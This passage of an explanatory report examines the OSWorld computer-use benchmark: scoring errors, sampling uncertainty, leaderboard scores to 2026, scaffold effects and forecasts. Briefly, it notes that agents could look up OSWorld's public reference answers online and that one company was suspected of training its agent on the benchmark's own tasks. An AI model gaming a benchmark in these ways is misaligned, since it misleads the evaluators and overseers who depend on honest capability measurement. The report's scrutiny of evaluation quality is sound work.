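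False negatives made up 17.5 per cent of failures, not of all tasks. If that share held for every agent, a score of 60 per cent would be about 6 points too low, and a score of 80 per cent about 3 points too low. However, the share probably grows as agents improve, because a better agent makes fewer real mistakes while a faulty script keeps rejecting the same correct answers. The sample also drew about equally on each group of software, so multi-application tasks, which make up more than a quarter of the benchmark, had less weight than they do in a normal score.

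### Success that agents didn't earn

Dong and colleagues examined no runs scored as successful, so their audit can't show how often OSWorld gives credit for wrong or incomplete work. Epoch AI found scoring scripts that were too lax but didn't publish a count. The rate of false positives is so far unknown, and they could partly or wholly cancel out the false negatives.

Zhu and colleagues assessed OSWorld against a checklist for agent benchmarks. It met eight of ten criteria for task setup, two of three for scoring, and six of 13 for reporting. They marked it down because its scripts ignore harmful side effects and because the lab had not reported how well a trivial agent would do. They found that an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The problem is much smaller on OSWorld, where an agent that always declares failure scores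 only about 8 per cent.

The checklist is a weak test of the scripts themselves because several of its ratings rely on the original paper's description of its own quality checks. For example, Zhu and colleagues credited OSWorld with recognising every valid final state, but later the same month XLANG Lab published its examples of valid solutions that the scripts had rejected.

Agents could also, in principle, look up the expected results, because OSWorld's reference files are public and its virtual machines are connected to the internet. Epoch AI raised this possibility but knew of no case where it had happened.

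### Sampling error

Even with perfect tasks and scripts, a score would have some statistical uncertainty. If the 361 tasks were an independent random sample of computer work, the standard error of a success rate p would be √(p(1 − p)/361). At 80 per cent, the standard error would be 2.1 percentage points and the 95 per cent margin of error about 4 points. Partial credit can make the margin slightly smaller. But many tasks use the same program and require similar skills, so they aren't fully independent, and the true margin may be larger.

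Two agents can be compared more precisely when they attempt the same tasks, because only the tasks on which their results differ matter. Suppose agent A passes 24 tasks that agent B fails, and B passes 16 that A fails. A's score is 2.2 points higher, but the margin of error is about 3.4 points, so the lead could easily be chance. McNemar's test, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used for such comparisons, leads to the same conclusion. Its statistic is (24 − 16)²/(24 + 16) = 1.6, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level.

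Someone who only wants to know how an agent does on these 361 tasks can ignore the uncertainty from sampling tasks, but results still vary from run to run. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5 ten times in a scaffold called Agent S3. It passed about 78 per cent of tasks at least once but only about 36 per cent all ten times, so on roughly four tasks in ten the result depended on the run. Small differences in the set-up can also matter. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average success rate fell from 70.2 to 67.5 per cent.

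## Scores reported by laboratories and predictions by forecasters

At the end of 2024, the highest known OSWorld score was 24.5 per cent. By August 2026, a single model had reached 86 per cent and a more elaborate agent had passed 90 per cent. Some of these scores come from developers' tests of their own models, published at launch. Others come from XLANG Lab's verified leaderboard, which Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces as of 7 August 2026.

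In the table, a "simple" scaffold lets one model work from the screen without a code tool. All the frameworks can run code, and some combine several models. A dash means the step budget is unclear.

| Date | Agent | Score | Version | Scaffold | Step budget | Score from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | 38% | Original | Developer's own | 200 | Developer |
| July 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 43.9% | Verified | Simple | 50 | Leaderboard |
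| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | Verified | Framework | 150 | Leaderboard |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | Verified | Developer's own | – | Developer |
| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 69.9% | Verified | Framework, best of 10 runs | 100 | Leaderboard |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | Verified | Framework, best of 10 runs | 100 | Leaderboard |
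| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75% | Verified | Developer's own | – | Developer |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | Verified | Developer's own | – | Developer |
| July 2026 | Intelligence Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Verified | Framework | 100 | Leaderboard |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Verified | Simple | 100 | Leaderboard |

The cleanest comparison over time is among Anthropic's models on the leaderboard, which all used a simple scaffold and a budget of 100 steps. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 41.4 per cent in July 2025, Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9 per cent in October, Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1 per cent the following March, and Fable 5 scored 86.0 per cent in August. XLANG Lab kept editing tasks during that time, but changes to about a tenth of the instructions could explain only a small part of the 45-point rise.

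Anthropic's own figures are close to the leaderboard's. The company reported 61.4 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, against 62.9 on the leaderboard. For Fable 5, R&D World (2026) cites a score of 85.0 per cent from Anthropic's documentation, one point below the leaderboard's. The same comparison lists Opus 4.8 at 83.4 per cent. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is its most honest AI model yet* gives the same score for Opus 4.8 and 82.8 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

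The ranking of the top models is less certain than the trend. Most leaderboard entries come from a single run, which is why their standard deviation is listed as 0.0. Holo3, a specialised model from H Company, averaged 80.4 per cent over two runs, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If other models vary as much from run to run, Fable 5's lead of 2.6 points over Claude Opus 5, which scored 83.4 per cent, could be due to chance. Alibaba has reported 86.1 per cent for Qwen3.8-Max, according to Steel.dev, an independent tracker. That is 0.1 points above Fable 5, a difference of less than one task.

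The leaderboard is also a poor guide to how the largest companies compare. The only OpenAI models on it with a simple scaffold are o3 and the model behind Operator, both from 2025, and it has no Google models with one. OpenAI itself reported OSWorld-Verified scores of 75 per cent for GPT-5.4 and, according to R&D World, 78.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. More recently, OpenAI published OSWorld 2.0 results for GPT-6 Astra, and Google reported a partial score of 69.2 per cent on the same benchmark for Gemini 4 Argon. Steel.dev notes that Google's figure is the best of three runs on a subset of the tasks.

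### How the set-up changes a score

The leaderboard includes several agents that attempted the same tasks with different step budgets.

| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| Operator's model | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| CoACT-1 | 39.8% | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| Agent S2.5 with o3 | 39.0% | 54.2% | 56.0% |

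With 15 steps, o3 scored barely higher than an agent that declares every task impossible, and its score was two and a half times as high with 100 steps. But Operator's model and Claude 4 Sonnet gained nothing from going beyond 50 steps, while Sonnet 4.5 gained almost five points.

The scaffold made an even bigger difference to o3. Researchers at Salesforce and the University of Hong Kong paired it with Jedi, a small model trained for grounding, and the pair scored 42.4 per cent with 15 steps and 51.0 per cent with 100. On its own, o3 could apparently often choose the right action but not find where to click, which was also the most common problem among the agents of 2024.

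In its July 2025 rerun, XLANG Lab found that frameworks scored 45 to 61 per cent, general models 35 to 44 per cent, and specialised computer-use models 25 to 40 per cent. A year later, Fable 5 with a simple scaffold beat every framework except Intelligence Indeed's. A framework can still raise a weaker model's score a lot. Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1 per cent on its own and 81.5 per cent in a framework made by the company Pointer. With Opus 4.7, the same framework scored 83.6 per cent, less than a point above Anthropic's own result for that model.

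Developers also adjust their own scaffolds. According to gentic.news, Opus 4.7 reached 82.8 per cent after Anthropic fixed a tool for zooming in on the screen and raised the limit on the model's output per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens.

Another way to raise a score is to attempt each task several times and submit the best attempt. Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6 per cent with one attempt per task and scored 69.9 per cent when it made ten and chose among them. In the reliability study by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, the same agent and model passed about 78 per cent of tasks at least once in ten runs, so a perfect method of choosing might have added several more points.

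An unsuitable set-up can also make a strong model score very low. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, another tracker, lists GPT-5.2 at 8.6 per cent and GPT-5.4 at 75 per cent. An agent would get about 8.6 per cent by giving up on every task, so GPT-5.2 probably had a scaffold it couldn't use properly, though some of the gap may be real progress between the two versions.

### "84.4% of human capability"

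When XLANG Lab announced the results of its rerun, it wrote that the best systems had reached "84.4% of human capability". The lab had divided CoACT-1's success rate of 60.76 per cent by the students' 72 per cent. (With the unrounded human score of 72.36 per cent, the answer is 84.0.)

CoACT-1's success rate was 84 per cent of the students', but the agent and the students may have passed different tasks. Depending on the overlap, CoACT-1 passed between 46 and 84 per cent of the tasks that the students passed. The students also worked on the original tasks and CoACT-1 on the repaired ones, so the two success rates aren't strictly comparable.

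The ratio also has no natural upper limit. By the same calculation, Fable 5 would have 119 per cent of human capability, although it only passed more of these tasks than the students did.

### The first scores above the human result

In October 2025, a little-known company called AGI, Inc. claimed a score of 76.3 per cent for its agent, AGI-0, which became the first agent listed above 72 per cent on the official leaderboard. The best established result at the time was 69.9 per cent. Observers suspected that the company had trained the agent on the benchmark's own tasks. The entry later disappeared from the leaderboard, but the company stood by its claim and left its results available to download.

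In December, Simular (2025), the company that develops Agent S, announced that Agent S3's score of 72.6 per cent was the first above the human level. It was 0.24 percentage points higher than the score of the students who set that level, a difference of less than one task. Agent S3 also chose among ten attempts at each task, whereas the students apparently had one.

General-purpose models followed within a few months. Future Humanism (2026) described GPT-5.4 as the first to pass the human score, with 75 per cent in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released a month earlier by Anthropic, has a score of 72.7 per cent on LLM Stats, so it may have passed the human score first, by a fraction of a point. Both leads over the human score were small enough to be due to chance in the sampling of tasks. By that spring, several agents had scored above 80 per cent, a lead too large for chance to be a plausible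 explanation.

### AI 2027 and the dispute over versions

Forecasters had begun to use OSWorld to measure progress before laboratories reported these scores. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, forecast that agents would score 65 per cent by the middle of that year, up from Operator's 38 per cent.

The LessWrong post *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged the AI 2027 scenario's OSWorld forecast nearly right. In the scenario, agents reach the target score in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62 per cent in late September, and Agent S3 with GPT-5 reached 70 per cent in early October.

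Aaron Staley objected that the forecast was about the original OSWorld, while these scores came from OSWorld-Verified. Critics noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 28 per cent on the original and 35.8 per cent on the repaired version. If the repair had made the benchmark easier, the equivalent score on the original might be closer to 56 per cent, and the forecast would clearly have missed. The post's author replied that Operator's score had fallen from 38 to 31 per cent, and that human performance was about 70 per cent on both versions.

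The point about human performance fails because the 72 per cent comes from the original tasks alone, a doubt one critic raised in the thread. The comparison of Operator's scores is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI allowed Operator 200 steps when it scored 38 per cent. A commenter on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* gives OpenAI's results for fewer steps. With 50 steps, Operator's score barely changed, from 32.6 per cent on the original version to 31.3 per cent on the repaired one. With 100 steps, it fell from 36 to 30.5 per cent.

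The two scores aren't directly comparable even at equal step budgets, because OpenAI ran one test and XLANG Lab the other, using different scaffolds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores have the same problem, so neither pair shows how much the repair changed the benchmark's difficulty. The critic who had called the forecast a huge miss withdrew the claim that progress was obviously slower than predicted, after finding other agents whose scores differed little between versions.

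Measuring the rise within one version of the benchmark avoids part of the problem. *AI 2027* forecast an increase of 27 points from Operator's score. On OSWorld-Verified, the best score at the end of August 2025 was CoACT-1's 60.8 per cent, 29 points above Operator and 25 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By this measure, progress was about as fast as predicted, although the gain depended on a framework that could run code.

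The post's author considered a month's delay trivial. Critics replied that the forecast covered only about five months, so one month was a fifth or more of the period, and that even sceptics of the scenario would have expected similar progress in 2025. A near miss over such a short period is weak evidence about the scenario's much bolder claims for 2027.

*AI 2027* also predicted that a leading company would have an agent scoring 80 per cent by December 2025 and release it in April 2026. The forecast for the public release was close, since Holo3's verified score of 80.4 per cent dates from 20 April. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by AI Futures Project, concluded that measurable progress overall had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. It doesn't discuss OSWorld separately. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, *AI 2027* had predicted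 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5 per cent.

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and forecasts about AI, asked a larger group to predict the best OSWorld score at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The record at the time was 24.5 per cent, set by OSCAR, a scaffold running GPT-4o with numbered boxes on its screenshots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 22.0 per cent from screenshots alone.

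The median forecast was 60 per cent, below the final result of 72.6 per cent, even though half of the respondents thought that machines would be able to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, which analysed the survey with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the respondents as mostly early in their careers and inclined to expect fast progress.

Forecasters who expected a high score tended to see OSWorld as a set of engineering problems that more work would solve. Those who expected a low score thought the benchmark depended on understanding images, a weakness of language models at the time. Epoch AI considers this argument overstated because agents can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface, though few people knew this at the time of the forecasts. The later success of frameworks that run code fits Epoch AI's view. But Fable 5 scored 86 per cent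 without a code tool, which suggests that models also became much better at using the screen.

The respondents knew they might be wrong. Of the 127 who gave a valid 80 per cent interval, 86 per cent had a range that included the result. Epoch AI may have calculated this share before the result changed, since it originally listed the result as 66.3 per cent.

Epoch AI's correction doesn't explain the change, but Epoch AI seems to have overlooked a framework at first. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.3 per cent, while Agent S3, a framework that used Opus 4.5 together with GPT-5, scored 72.6 per cent. Agent S3 qualified because the survey asked for the best AI system "across any method". It would have been easy to miss because the leaderboard's default view showed only models with simple scaffolds. On Manifold, where people bet on the same question, one trader admitted missing this, and another admitted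 misreading the question as being about models rather than systems.

The survey's rules left room to dispute the new result too. They excluded making several attempts and using the official scoring script to choose the best, because the students had no access to the script. Agent S3 made ten attempts but, according to another trader, chose among them without knowing which were correct. This follows the rule's wording, although ten attempts are still an advantage over one.

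The rules also limited the computing cost to what a person would earn for the same work. A typical OSWorld task took the students about two minutes. At $30 an hour, that work is worth about a dollar. Ten attempts of up to 100 steps each could easily cost more, and Simular did not state the cost when it announced the record.

The choice of version was uncertain too. Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, wrote on Manifold during 2025 that the question should be resolved on the original OSWorld, if necessary by estimating a score, but the organisers used a score from OSWorld-Verified. This probably didn't change whether the result was above or below the median forecast, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored at most ten points higher on OSWorld-Verified than on the original, and subtracting ten points from 72.6 still leaves more than 60.

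AGI-0's score of 76.3 per cent was higher than the survey's result but was not used. The rules allowed the organisers to adjust or disqualify a score if there was evidence that training on the benchmark had substantially raised it.

Forecasts made later in the year were closer. In June 2025, Metaculus' question of the same name (2024) had a median of 72.3 per cent, which was almost exactly right. Only 11 people had taken part, and they had seen six more months of progress than the survey's respondents. They may also have chosen figures near the human score of 72.4 per cent because it seemed a natural stopping point.

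### Trackers, time and cost

Websites that collect benchmark scores list very different top scores for OSWorld. LLM Stats ranks 18 models using only self-reported scores, with Opus 4.6 first at 72.7 per cent. Steel.dev mixes self-reported and verified results, and in October 2026 it ranked Qwen3.8-Max first at 86.1 per cent. The official leaderboard had already listed an agent at 90.2 per cent in July. A claim about the "best OSWorld score" therefore means little without the version, date and type of agent.

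Epoch AI also tracks OSWorld 2.0 and uses the share of tasks completed in full as its main figure. Other publishers are less careful about which measure they report. In August 2026, Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) credited the company's agent, Sai, with a "73% success rate". An October update gave a partial score of 77.3 per cent and a completion rate of 41.7 per cent, so the 73 per cent was almost certainly a partial score.

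In its analysis of the survey, Epoch AI found that models' OSWorld scores correlated closely with their scores on benchmarks for coding, machine learning research and cybersecurity. It suggested that all of these scores may partly reflect the same underlying ability. If so, adding OSWorld to an index of general AI progress provides less new information than one would expect from its different subject matter.

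None of these rankings measures whether an agent is fast or cheap enough to be useful. The verified leaderboard reports each agent's step budget but not its time or cost. The step budget is a poor substitute because a step can be a single click or a script that edits a whole spreadsheet.

Some developers have started to publish both scores and time per task for OSWorld 2.0. In simulations by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes. These must be partial scores, since Sol had completed only 27.3 per cent of tasks on the public leaderboard. Astra's 40 minutes is less than half the 1.6 hours a person would need for a typical task, but it often left part of the work undone.

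Unfinished tasks also raise the cost of each completed one. Simular reports an average cost of $14.34 per task for Sai. With a completion rate of 41.7 per cent, that comes to about $34 for each task completed in full. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $72.40 per task and completed one in five, which comes to about $350 per completed task. The comparison is rough because the tests used different releases of the benchmark and Simular measured its own product.
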